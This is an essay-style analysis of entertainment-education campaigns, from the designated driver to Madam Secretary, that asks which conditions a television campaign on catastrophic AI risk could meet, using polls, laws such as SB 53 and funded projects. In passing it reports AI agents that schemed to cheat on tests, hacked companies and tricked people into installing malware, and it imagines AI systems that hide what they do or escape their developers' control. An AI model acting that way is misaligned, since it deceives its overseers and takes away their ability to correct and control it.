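A campaign probably needs a shared audience more when it promotes a new norm than when it directs people to a clinic or a hotline. Someone who watched *Cheers* in 1989 could assume that their friends had also heard of designated drivers, and could ask who was driving that night without explaining. That assumption isn't safe for someone who gets an idea from a video chosen for them alone. But a viewer can visit a clinic even if none of their friends have seen the same programme. *East Los High*, which the Population Media Center made for young Latinos using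 Sabido's method, ran for five seasons on the streaming service Hulu. The centre's president, William Ryerson, and Negussie Teffera report in Frank and Falzone's collection that in the first month, more than 27,000 viewers went from the show's website to Planned Parenthood's page about reproductive health services. Those viewers may not have gone on to visit a clinic, but the series directed them to a service without reaching most of the country.

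### The cases compared

The climate row covers the recent work of Good Energy and HH&S, and the family planning row covers Sabido's serials in Mexico. A question mark means the case only partly meets the condition or the evidence is inconclusive.

| Case | Action | Service | Agreement | Concern | Channels | Script | Insiders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy | ? | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | No | Yes | Enrolment rose, by a disputed amount |
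| Family planning | ? | Yes | ? | ? | Yes | No | Yes | Clinic visits rose |
| Designated driver | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Practice spread, effect on deaths uncertain |
| Recycling | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Practice spread, mostly for other reasons |
| "Squash It!" | ? | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | Phrase spread, effect on violence unknown |
| Mentoring | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | ? | Some growth, cause unknown |
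| Distracted driving | ? | Yes | ? | ? | No | Yes | ? | No known effect |
| Climate | No | No | No | Yes | No | ? | Yes | More mentions in some films, no known effect on behaviour |

Climate fails on agreement because some Americans dismiss the problem and fossil fuel companies would lose sales. The reasons for the question marks are as follows:

| Case | Condition | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
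| Literacy | Action | Enrolling is quick, but the course is not |
| Family planning | Action | Visiting a clinic is a small step, but many women had to persuade a husband |
| Family planning | Agreement | The government was in favour, but many religious people were not |
| Literacy, family planning | Concern | A government programme doesn't show that the public was worried |
| Recycling | Service | Many Americans still had no kerbside collection |
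| "Squash It!" | Action | Walking away takes seconds but can cost a teenager his friends' respect |
| "Squash It!" | Service | Leaving one fight requires no service, but staying out of the next may |
| Mentoring | Channels | The big networks joined in, but cable had already divided the audience |
| Mentoring | Script | One line can mention a mentor, but showing what one does takes longer |
| "Squash It!", mentoring | Insiders | Many celebrities helped, but Harvard names nobody who opened doors as Grant Tinker had |
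| Distracted driving | Action | Putting a phone away is easy once, but drivers must do it on every journey |
| Distracted driving | Agreement | Most drivers disapprove but do it anyway, and carmakers compete to install screens |
| Distracted driving | Concern | Drivers fear one another, but no movement like MADD has formed |
| Distracted driving | Insiders | Quincy Jones and Arianna Huffington agreed to help publicise it, which is less than Tinker did |
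| Climate | Script | A passing remark is easy to write, but few remarks include anything viewers can do |

Counting the conditions a campaign meets would be a poor way to predict its success. Family planning clearly meets only three, as many as mentoring and one fewer than "Squash It!". Yet a later family planning serial in Tanzania has better evidence behind it than any campaign in the table. The designated driver campaign is the only one that meets all seven, which is unsurprising because most of the list was written to explain it.

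### How far to trust the list

Organisers are well placed to know what helped them, but they have reason to prefer explanations they can take credit for, such as choosing a good message and winning over Hollywood, to luck. Winsten told Kunkle that he had been lucky with the 1988 writers' strike, because the writers had nothing to do but meet him. Neither of his published lists mentions the strike, so a campaigner who followed them would still have to get the attention of writers who were busy working.

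Failures are harder to find than successes. The Harvard Center for Health Communication's history of its own work covers the designated driver, "Squash It!", mentoring and a project on smoking in films, but not Project Look Out. The Youth Endowment Fund's *Media Campaigns Technical Report* (2022) cites researchers who could find no evaluation of Britain's first mass media campaign on the sexual abuse of women and girls. Frank and Falzone note that many evaluations of entertainment-education never reach the academic literature. If dozens of forgotten campaigns also had a simple action, a friendly network and no opponents, these conditions matter much less than the successes suggest.

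The conditions also tend to occur together. Insiders and free airtime are easier to get for an issue that nobody opposes, and an action that is simple to perform is usually simple to write into a scene. Seven conditions that can each hold or not make 128 possible combinations, and eight cases cover at most eight of them. Even with perfect records of these campaigns, researchers couldn't separate the effect of one condition from the effects of the rest.

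Some conditions could accompany success even if the scripts had no effect. Public concern and weak opposition also help legislators pass laws and police enforce them. Deaths from drunk driving could therefore have fallen fastest under these conditions whether or not *Cheers* contributed.

The list may also leave out an important condition, which is whether a campaign asks people to start doing something or to stop. Literacy, family planning, recycling and mentoring campaigns all asked people to start, and Winsten's slogan made even sober driving sound like a role to take on. His work on phone use at the wheel asked drivers to stop. Snyder, Fleming-Milici and colleagues pooled studies of American health campaigns in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Mediated Health Communication Campaigns* and found generally small effects. The Communication Initiative's summary of that work distinguishes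 campaigns that promote a new behaviour from those that try to end an old one. Winsten seems to have seen the problem, since he turned "don't use your phone" into "scan the road", but drivers still had to give up the phone.

Winsten named the obstacles to changing drivers' phone habits four years before he launched his campaign. This counts in the list's favour, because an explanation offered in advance deserves more trust than one made up afterwards. But it was a single prediction, and he said only that the job would be harder.

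### Necessary or only helpful

A specific first step and a way to take it look closest to necessary. Sabido's viewers could register for a class or go to a clinic, drinkers could agree on a driver, and households could use a bin if they had one. Each of these practices became more common, though how much television contributed is uncertain. The mentoring and distracted-driving campaigns show that a service is not enough by itself. The need for a specific first step also applies only to campaigns that promote one particular action. The Rwandan radio drama *Musekeweya* promoted no single action and had no clinic to recommend, but its listeners still became more willing to disagree in public.

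A large action can begin with a small request. Learning to read takes far longer than mentoring for an evening, but the literacy serial could simply ask people to register, and they stood to gain from what followed. A mentor gives up time for someone else's benefit, so a small request probably matters most when the person who acts gets little in return.

Broad agreement helps, but family planning succeeded without it. Sabido had to negotiate support that the literacy serial got with almost no effort, so campaigners can sometimes create this condition themselves. In 2007, Harvard's project on smoking in films also made progress on an issue with a powerful industry on the other side, by persuading the Motion Picture Association of America to consider smoking when rating films. But that project only needed one organisation to change a rule it controlled, and viewers didn't have to do anything.

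The role of public concern is less clear. Concern preceded the designated driver and recycling campaigns, but it also preceded "Squash It!" and the climate campaigns, so it doesn't guarantee success. The Mexican cases are too uncertain to show whether a campaign can succeed without it.

Having a few dominant channels matters when campaigners want to change what a whole country takes for granted. *East Los High* managed without them because it had a narrower audience and a service to offer. A message that fits in one line of script is necessary only for campaigners who depend on other people's programmes. The campaigners behind the literacy and family planning serials made their own programmes and did not need one.

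Every campaign needs a way to get its message on screen, but it doesn't have to rely on an insider with a personal stake. The White House drug office gained access with advertising credits, and the Population Media Center produced its own series. Relying on one insider is also risky, as Sabido found when his patron at Televisa died.

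## Whether AI risk offers an action that viewers could copy

Campaigns that promoted a particular behaviour seem to have needed a specific first step and a place where viewers could take it. For AI risk, five actions might serve as that first step. A family can agree on a password to guard against cloned voices, a user can check a chatbot's answers, and a constituent can write to a legislator. An employee of an AI company can report a safety concern, and an official can require tests before a company releases a model.

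### What any viewer could do

Criminals can use AI to copy a person's voice from a short recording, then ring a relative and ask for money. In December 2024 the FBI advised families to agree on a secret word to identify genuine callers. The family has to choose the word before the call comes, just as drinkers have to choose a driver before the first drink. A scene showing the word in use would take half a minute: a grandmother hears her grandson crying that he has been arrested, she asks him for the word, and the caller hangs up. Families can agree on a word without any outside service.

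The password prevents fraud, but it doesn't affect whether a company builds a system it can't control. It could even do some harm if viewers decided they had dealt with AI. Kathryn Montgomery feared that television's small environmental lessons would have the same effect.

Television has already shown someone checking an AI system's work. The Fulcrum describes an episode of *The Pitt* in which a doctor introduces an AI tool that saves time by writing up patients' notes. The tool impresses the junior doctors, then gets a medication wrong, and another physician catches the error. The scene models checking well because the danger is obvious and a competent person deals with it. HH&S was advising on the season, according to the Norman Lear Center's *Life and Death in The Pitt* (2025), but that doesn't show that it suggested the storyline.

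Almost anyone who uses a chatbot could check its answers in the same way, against a drug label, a pharmacist or the original document. People who get used to checking may also expect companies to check their more powerful systems. But checking only works when a person can recognise the mistake. Loss of control is most worrying when the people in charge can't tell what a system is doing, and this kind of checking wouldn't help them.

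Writing to a legislator has a clearer connection to catastrophic risk, since legislators can regulate AI companies. Nearly any adult in a democracy can do it, and the office that receives the letter already exists. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, calls emails to politicians "completely overpowered" in *Take action*. ControlAI's *Resources for supporters* offers guides and tools for people who want to engage politically.

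A letter is harder to dramatise than a password because a character typing an email makes a weak scene and any reward comes months later. A writer could instead show a legislator who asks her staff how many people have written about AI, hears that sixty did so this week, and decides to read the bill.

Viewers also need to know what to ask for. PauseAI's *Get Involved* lists five petitions for supporters with five minutes to spare, with titles ranging from "International AI Treaty" to "Demand Responsible AI". Sabido's literacy serial directed viewers to the same kind of class, but viewers who wrote to their representatives about AI could ask for opposite things. To prevent that, a campaign would need to back a particular bill, which could pass or fail before the series aired.

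### What employees and officials could do

A safety researcher at an AI company might learn that a model has failed a test and that her managers plan to release it anyway. Perhaps a few thousand people could ever be in her position, but they do have ways to report the problem. Under SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, large AI developers may not punish employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report such a danger to the authorities. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. The developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. The European Union's AI Office opened an online tool for whistleblowers in November 2025.

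Of the five actions, whistleblowing would make the best television, because the researcher could lose her career and her friends. But writers like to show what a whistleblower suffers, which could put viewers off reporting. A serial built on Sabido's method would have to reward her for reporting, and it would have to be accurate about the law. A scene in which an accountant at the company reported something he overheard could mislead viewers about who is protected, because SB 53 protects only people whose jobs concern these risks.

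An official who required tests before release could do more to prevent catastrophe than any of the other characters, but only if the tests detected the danger and someone had the power to block a model that failed. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most powerful models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and gives the European Commission power to enforce this from August 2026. California's SB 53 is weaker. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and, when they release a new model, a summary of their risk assessments, but they don't need anyone's permission to release it.

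Political dramas often show officials making decisions like this. One could show a commissioner refusing to rush when a company's lawyer tells her that a competitor is releasing its model on Friday. Hardly any viewers could copy her, but they might come to want their own officials to act the same way.

### Easy actions and important ones

| Action | Who could do it | What receives it | Cost to the person | Effect on catastrophic risk |
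|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family password | Anyone with a phone | Nothing needed | Minutes | None |
| Checking a chatbot | Anyone who uses one | A source or an expert | Minutes, many times over | Very little |
| Writing to a legislator | Most adults | The legislator's office | Minutes | Small, and only if many people write |
| Reporting a safety concern | A few thousand employees | Company channels, authorities in California and the EU | Possibly a career | Possibly large |
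| Requiring tests | A small number of officials and lawmakers | EU law, and Californian law in part | Political opposition | Large if the tests work |

The actions most like choosing a designated driver do the least to prevent catastrophe, and few people can take the actions that could do the most. This is because the danger of losing control of an advanced AI system comes mainly from a few companies, so millions of careful users wouldn't make up for one careless developer. Drunk driving, by contrast, consisted of millions of separate journeys, so each sober driver removed a little of the danger whatever everyone else did.

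Some AI catastrophes would depend on what many people do, though. Someone who used AI to attack hospitals and power companies could use thousands of badly protected computers to do it. An AI system that escaped its developer's control would also need computers to run on. Installing a security update takes a few minutes, the device supplies it, and every updated computer is harder to attack. Installing updates is the strongest counterexample, because millions of people could do it and it affects the risk of catastrophe at least slightly. But professionals run the systems whose failure would be disastrous, and a sufficiently capable attacker could find flaws that no update has fixed.

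Viewers could also copy the act of reporting an incident. SB 53 required California's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for members of the public, as well as companies, to report critical safety incidents. Most viewers will never see one, since the term covers events as serious as a loss of control that injures someone. But the number who might is probably growing, because more people now supervise AI systems at work. A scene could show a hospital technician who realises that a system has been hiding what it does and finds out whom to call.

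Customers could also leave an AI company that has a poor safety record. Switching chatbots is easier than buying a Prius, but customers would need someone they trusted to compare the companies on safety. Enough of them would also have to switch for the company to lose a significant amount of money.

None of these actions is both available to many viewers and highly effective. Campaigners can argue that they don't need such an action, because a drama could instead change which policies people support or how much they care about them, or reach the few people who make the decisions.

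### HH&S and nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons present the same difficulty, since no household can prevent a nuclear war. HH&S has worked on the subject since 2015 with a grant from N Square, an initiative that encourages new ideas for reducing the nuclear threat. In Frank and Falzone's collection, Folb and Rosenthal name six series that HH&S consulted with, including *NCIS: Los Angeles*, *Hawaii Five-O* and *Madam Secretary*, most of which made episodes that touched on the issue. HH&S also held panels for writers, and its *Going Nuclear* describes a workshop in which television writers taught nuclear experts to communicate better.

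*Madam Secretary*, a CBS drama about an American secretary of state, went furthest. According to Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that wants to eliminate nuclear weapons, its president Joe Cirincione and other experts explained to the showrunners what would happen if the White House believed that missiles were on their way. The writers used the scenario in "Night Watch", the fourth-season finale, in May 2018. In the episode, the president hears of an attack and has minutes to respond. He orders retaliation, but his staff discover that a simulation caused the alarm and cancel the strike with seconds to spare. The secretary of state then argues for taking the country's land-based missiles off hair-trigger alert, which keeps them ready to launch within minutes.

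The episode drew 8.73 million viewers. Hollywood, Health & Society's *Madam Secretary, Nuclear Threats and International Security* reports that the organisation arranged for experts to comment on Twitter during the broadcast, and that the series stayed among the site's top ten topics for two hours. The next day, about 6,000 people followed an online question session with Ernest Moniz, a former secretary of energy. These numbers show that people paid attention, but not that anyone changed their mind.

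Kim (2020), in *Nightwatch*, looked for such a change by surveying 295 regular viewers of the series before and after the finale, which 180 of them watched. Those who saw it improved their score on a test of nuclear knowledge by about a sixth of a question more than those who didn't. Kim treats this difference as significant, although its p-value of 0.053 is just above her 0.05 threshold. She found no significant difference in attitudes to nuclear policy, in people's sense that they could do anything about it, or in their intention to take political action.

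The survey was too small to rule out an effect on attitudes. Kim's estimate is compatible with anything from a slight fall in support for safer policies to a rise of nearly half a point on a seven-point scale. The viewers also chose whether to watch.

Kim then divided the sample by political belief. Liberal, dovish people who saw the episode gained about 0.4 of a question more than similar people who missed it, but conservative, hawkish people improved about as much whether or not they watched. She suggests that viewers may dismiss the parts of a story that don't fit their beliefs. But chance may account for some of the difference between the groups, because conservatives who missed the episode improved more than liberals who missed it, and the episode can't explain that.

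Kim also examined 3,629 tweets about the series from the week of the finale. In most of those she classified by theme, people said how much they enjoyed the show and its characters, and other storylines competed with the nuclear one. Folb and Rosenthal mention the gain in knowledge in their chapter but leave out the lack of change in attitudes and intentions. They report no evaluation of the other nuclear storylines.

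HH&S got an expert's argument about an obscure policy into a popular drama, where the secretary of state made it herself. The only study of its effect on viewers found that they may have learned slightly more about the policy but did not become noticeably keener to change it. This is the nearest precedent for a campaign on AI testing rules.

### Support for a policy

Other dramas have done better. Tiwathia, Thulin and colleagues found in *Small Screen, Big Impact* that a climate episode of *Madam Secretary* increased support for government action, and that many of the changes in attitude lasted at least two weeks. A single episode can therefore influence views on policy, though passing a law usually takes longer than two weeks.

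Folb and Rosenthal describe a study of *Royal Pains*, a medical drama that gave 11 minutes of one episode to a transgender teenager with health problems. Regular viewers who saw the story were more supportive of transgender people, and of policies that affect them, than regular viewers who missed it. News stories about transgender people had no such effect. The researchers had no time to survey anyone beforehand, so some of the difference may have existed before the episode aired. They also found similar differences after immigration storylines in three other series.

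Those stories gave viewers a particular person to sympathise with, whom a policy would help or harm. A rule that companies must test their AI models protects everyone slightly, so a writer would have to invent someone whom an untested model had hurt. The Ugandan films about absent teachers are a better comparison, because they also concerned an institution that wasn't doing its job, and they slightly raised support for collective action. An AI campaign could run the same kind of randomised trial and ask viewers months later whether companies should have to test their models.

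Surveys already find that most Americans support government rules for AI, so campaigners may do better to make those supporters care more than to win more agreement. Kim cites research on agenda setting, which holds that the more the mass media discuss a topic, the more importance the public gives it. This is a good reason to run many storylines over several years rather than rely on one memorable episode. The *Madam Secretary* study can't settle whether storylines have this effect, because Kim measured knowledge, attitudes and intentions but not whether nuclear weapons moved up viewers' list of concerns.

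### Reaching a few professionals

A small audience may be enough if its members have power, like the surgeons who saw *ER*'s checklist episode. Two films seem to have influenced presidents by accident.

In June 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. Days later he asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether this could really happen. The chairman looked into it and told Reagan the problem was worse than he thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. The journalist Fred Kaplan, who reconstructed these events, traces the directive to Reagan's question.

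Joe Biden saw a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI in the months before he signed a 2023 executive order on the technology. Among other things, the order required companies to give the government safety test results for their most powerful models. Bruce Reed, a senior aide, told the Associated Press that the film had given Biden more to worry about, but Biden's staff were already working on AI policy, so the film probably contributed little. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, which shows that a campaign that relies on one official's concern can lose its gains after the next election.

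Ordinary broadcasting is an inefficient way to reach a few thousand employees. *The Pitt* drew about 10 million American viewers in its first season, or 3 per cent of the population. If 5,000 people in the United States are close enough to a dangerous model to report on it, and they watch at the same rate, about 150 of them would see the episode. If it changed the behaviour of 2 per cent of those viewers, the upper end of what Rogers and Singhal expected from entertainment-education, that would be three people. Three could be enough to stop a dangerous release, but campaigners would reach many more by screening the episode at the companies.

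### What AI safety projects ask of their audiences

AI safety organisations already pay for some of this kind of work. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Southern California* (2023) describes a $170,000 grant to Hollywood, Health & Society (HH&S) for education about nuclear weapons and irresponsible uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons, and for encouraging positive visions of the future. HH&S had already given an award to "Killer Robots", a *Madam Secretary* episode about tiny drones that recognise people's faces and kill them. HH&S's *Events* lists "Slaughterbots to Utopias", a later discussion between experts and television writers.

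The two organisations also ran a scriptwriting contest with other partners. Hollywood, Health & Society (2022) required every entry to include a beneficial use of AI, along with themes of racial equity, climate change and peace. Hollywood, Health & Society (2023) announced that the pilot of a murder mystery set in a utopian town had won the $20,000 prize from a field of nearly 100 entries. The contest gave writers a reason to imagine AI going well, but the rules didn't require them to show how anyone had prevented a catastrophe, which is the part viewers might learn from.

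More recent projects deal with the risks directly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Narrative Project* (2026) is a $250,000 grant to get storytellers to cover AI safety in the mass media. Plausible Studios, a collective of writers, makes film and television stories about possible AI futures and advises other productions. It hopes viewers will "anticipate and influence the future". Neither project's description includes anything viewers should do.

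*The AI Doc*, a documentary released in American cinemas in March 2026, came with more definite requests. The Center for Humane Technology's *“The AI Doc” Opens Friday* asked people to see the film with friends, talk about it using a discussion guide, and join what the organisation calls the Human Movement. The organisation's co-founders appear in the film. Signing up on the movement's website is as easy as filling in an eye donation card, but unlike the card, it doesn't commit people to a definite action. New members still have to find out what to do. The Center also offers a report on what should change in laws, product design and cultural norms, but only governments and companies can act directly on most of it.

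Online video is the other main form. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, has turned to narrative videos about how superhuman AI might take over. A story about a takeover can frighten people without showing them anything to do. ControlAI has worked with creators on videos including "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", which is advertised as an even smaller action than choosing a designated driver.

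The Future of Life Institute's work with HH&S and the advice that Plausible Studios offers are both writer consultation, which counts as entertainment-education in the broad sense. But neither organization describes a designed drama, or a story in which a transitional character learns to take a particular action that viewers could copy. PauseAI already asks the public to write to politicians, an action that a drama could show, but it asks on its website and not through a character.

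## Whether AI risk has the agreement, allies and access of earlier campaigns

AI risk offers viewers no action as good as choosing a sober driver, but a campaign might still meet others of the seven conditions. The remaining five are agreement on the goal, earlier work that made people worry, a few channels that reach most of the audience, a message that fits into a short piece of script, and insiders with their own reason to help.

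### What the public agrees on

Most Americans worry about AI, but the number who expect a catastrophe depends heavily on how the question is asked. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But people can be somewhat concerned about something they think very unlikely, such as a plane crash. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), only 27 per cent of registered voters thought extinction was likely.

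Concern about AI in general is different again. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent the following summer, as ChatGPT became widely known, and was still 52 per cent in June 2026. Someone could be more concerned because of fake videos or because their bank now uses a chatbot to answer the phone.

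| Poll in 2026 | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited |
| Quinnipiac, September | Future AI threatening human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| Politico, September | Chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds at least moderate, 17% almost certain |
| The Argument, May and June | Human extinction because of AI | 27% likely |

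Even people who fear a catastrophe may be imagining one that humans cause deliberately. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own.

Voters who think extinction likely also seem to give AI little priority. Only 6 per cent of voters in The Argument's poll put AI among their top two issues. Exactly a quarter of all those polled thought extinction likely but left AI out. That means only about one in 14 of those who expected extinction ranked AI that high, hardly more than among everyone else. Interest may have grown since. In a CNN poll from September, 64 per cent of registered voters said AI and data centres would be very important in the midterm elections, according to a summary on a Korean news site by 김 (2026), *미국인 10명 중 9명 "AI, 기대보다 우려*. But voters can call any number of issues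 very important, and data centres may have mattered to them more than extinction did.

A campaign mainly needs agreement on its goal, and polls show much more of it. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent of Americans wanted to make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9 per cent were opposed. Support was close to the 91 per cent who wanted their friends to use designated drivers in 1987. In the CNN poll, majorities of both parties, 85 per cent of Democrats and 63 per cent of Republicans, thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI.

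Stronger measures divide people more. Sixty-four per cent of Americans would like a slower pace (Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026)), but CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow development without stopping it. Politico found that 48 per cent favoured an outright pause, including 58 per cent of Kamala Harris voters and 44 per cent of Trump voters. When Quinnipiac offered slowing down as an alternative, only 30 per cent chose to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. Senator Bernie Sanders goes further and wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026)). A drama promoting safety tests would start with far more of its audience in agreement than one promoting a ban.

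### What experts agree on

Surveys of experts appear to contradict one another. The best known, from 2023, asked AI researchers for the probability that future advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this version, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, adds in its *FAQ* that four versions of the question produced similar medians, although one was 10 per cent.

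*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports how 4,260 researchers answered a different question in the summer of 2024: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk, and 4 per cent named alignment and control, the problem of getting AI to do what people want. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation each came up more than twice as often. O'Donovan and colleagues think the earlier survey was badly framed because it treated researchers as forecasters.

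The two results are compatible, because a researcher who gives AI a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity and a 90 per cent chance of spreading disinformation in elections may reasonably name election disinformation rather than extinction. The second survey also had a response rate of 7.6 per cent, and AI has advanced a great deal since 2024.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks over the following five years. On average, the experts estimated a 21.5 per cent chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe if companies and governments took no new precautions, and a 12 per cent chance if they took "pragmatic" ones. But a catastrophe in this study could mean either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could count.

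Each expert picked the three risks that concerned them most, and no risk appeared on more than 27 per cent of the lists. A screenwriter who consulted three of them could easily hear about three different dangers. The experts agreed much more about who should act, and gave the main responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI.

Some people inside the companies are far more alarmed. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collects several of their estimates. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if nobody regulates or slows development. They know the technology well, but they chose to speak out as individuals, and their estimates rest on different assumptions. The Philadelphia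 Inquirer reports that most experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity.

The sceptics disagree among themselves too. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) argues that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build superintelligence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, although in their first tests expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. Their main claim is that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will limit the pace of AI's effects more than the technology will. For instance, an AI system might discover a drug in a week, but the clinical trials would still take years.

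Kapoor and colleagues want many kinds of defence against AI's risks, of which alignment is only one, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected. If they are right, a campaign about a sudden machine takeover would draw attention away from the hospitals, banks and power companies that need to withstand attacks by people using widely available AI.

One difficulty for this view is that slow institutions delay AI only when it depends on them to adopt it. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without needing approval from anyone there. But better defences might have kept the agents out, which is an argument for resilience. A drama about a hospital that survives such an attack could satisfy Kapoor and colleagues as well as many people they disagree with.

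### Companies as allies and opponents

Brewers could support the designated driver because the idea didn't ask anyone to buy less beer. Unlike brewers, people at AI companies say that their industry's product might end civilisation. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) recounts that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the leading American companies to cooperate in slowing down. Landymore reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea.

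Some of the same companies also fund political attacks on people who warn about AI risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes super PACs, political funds that can spend without limit, backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump. These funds call people who warn of catastrophe "doomers" and accuse them of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the doomers' rhetoric. The producers of a drama about an AI catastrophe would probably face similar accusations.

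OpenAI's two positions may be consistent, since a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still fight a law that would bind it before its rivals. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic employee quoted by Common Dreams, says developers carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe less responsible competitors would otherwise get there first. That gives each company a reason to want rules for all companies but resist rules that apply only to some.

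The alcohol industry's example suggests that AI companies would find it easiest to support the message "Always check what the chatbot tells you", which puts the responsibility on users and would lose a company few subscriptions. Saeri and colleagues' experts recommended nearly the opposite, since they thought the public was highly vulnerable to AI risks but not very responsible for dealing with them. A campaign that took company money for this message would invite the criticism DeJong and Wallack made of the designated driver.

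Company support might not even help with audiences. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the Politico poll, only 26 per cent thought the leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt, so many people evidently believe the warnings without trusting the leaders.

AI companies also have their own storytelling projects. In 2025 Google and Range Media Partners, a talent management company, announced AI on Screen, a programme that commissions short films about people's relationships with AI. OpenAI lent its tools and computing power to the animated film *Critterz* to show what AI can do for film-makers. Google's programme is closer to entertainment-education because its films are about AI, whereas *Critterz* mainly advertises AI as a tool. Film-makers can still do honest work with company funding, but a company is unlikely to commission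 a story in which an official stops it from releasing a product.

### Whether AI has had its Mothers Against Drunk Driving

Candy Lightner founded MADD after a drunk driver killed her daughter. Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that MADD soon had nearly 500 chapters and was very good at turning controversy into press coverage. Harvard Gazette reports Winsten's view that years of work by MADD and a similar students' group had prepared the ground for him. By 1988 that movement had "temporarily run out of steam", according to a case study excerpted by Harvard School of Public Health. So Winsten had to revive a concern that most Americans had already felt.

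Events in 2026 have done some of this for AI. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) describes AI agents that schemed to cheat on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software, and calls this "a warning shot". States have also passed AI safety laws, though far fewer than the hundreds they passed against drunk driving. The California State Senate lists California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, and a 2026 Illinois law that was the first to require outside safety auditors.

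Fear of extinction has probably grown too. In 2023, YouGov found that 18 per cent of Americans were very concerned about AI ending the human race and 28 per cent were somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac's figures in September 2026 were 38 and 35 per cent. Some of the increase may come from differences in the questions' wording, but YouGov got almost the same answers when it changed how it set up its question.

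The incidents lack a human victim. Nobody died because of the break-in at Hugging Face, and a technology company attracts less sympathy than Lightner's daughter did. The people most like Lightner are parents such as Megan Garcia, who sued the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son's suicide and has since campaigned for new laws. Her campaign may persuade legislators that AI companies need rules, but its aim is to protect children from chatbots, and achieving that would not keep an advanced system under control.

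Lawsuits over the incidents themselves are closer to the subject. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A case like this can keep an incident in the news for years and reveal internal documents that a screenwriter could use. But it doesn't create local chapters whose members keep visiting legislators after the coverage ends.

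AI may need such an organisation more than drunk driving did. By Sinha's count, safety fears have dominated public discussion of AI about once a year since 2023, when the Future of Life Institute organised an open letter calling for a pause. If each wave fades before the next, a drama that takes two years to make could come out when few people are thinking about the subject. This would matter less if the drama revived the fear, as Harvard's campaign apparently did for drunk driving.

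### Three networks and two sponsored videos

Winsten could count on three networks, but ControlAI, a British campaign group, has had to find viewers for each video. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. A video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science series *SciShow* that it sponsored got 1.8 million.

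Each sponsored video therefore had at least 200 times as many views as ControlAI's whole channel. This is a good argument for putting a message into programmes people already watch. But even if each of the 3.4 million views came from a different American, the two videos would have reached about 1 per cent of the country. The real share must be smaller, because YouTube's audience is international and some people watch twice.

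The sums are also much smaller for AI risk. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects by video creators and plans to spend $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year. The designated-driver campaign received free airtime worth more than $100 million a year.

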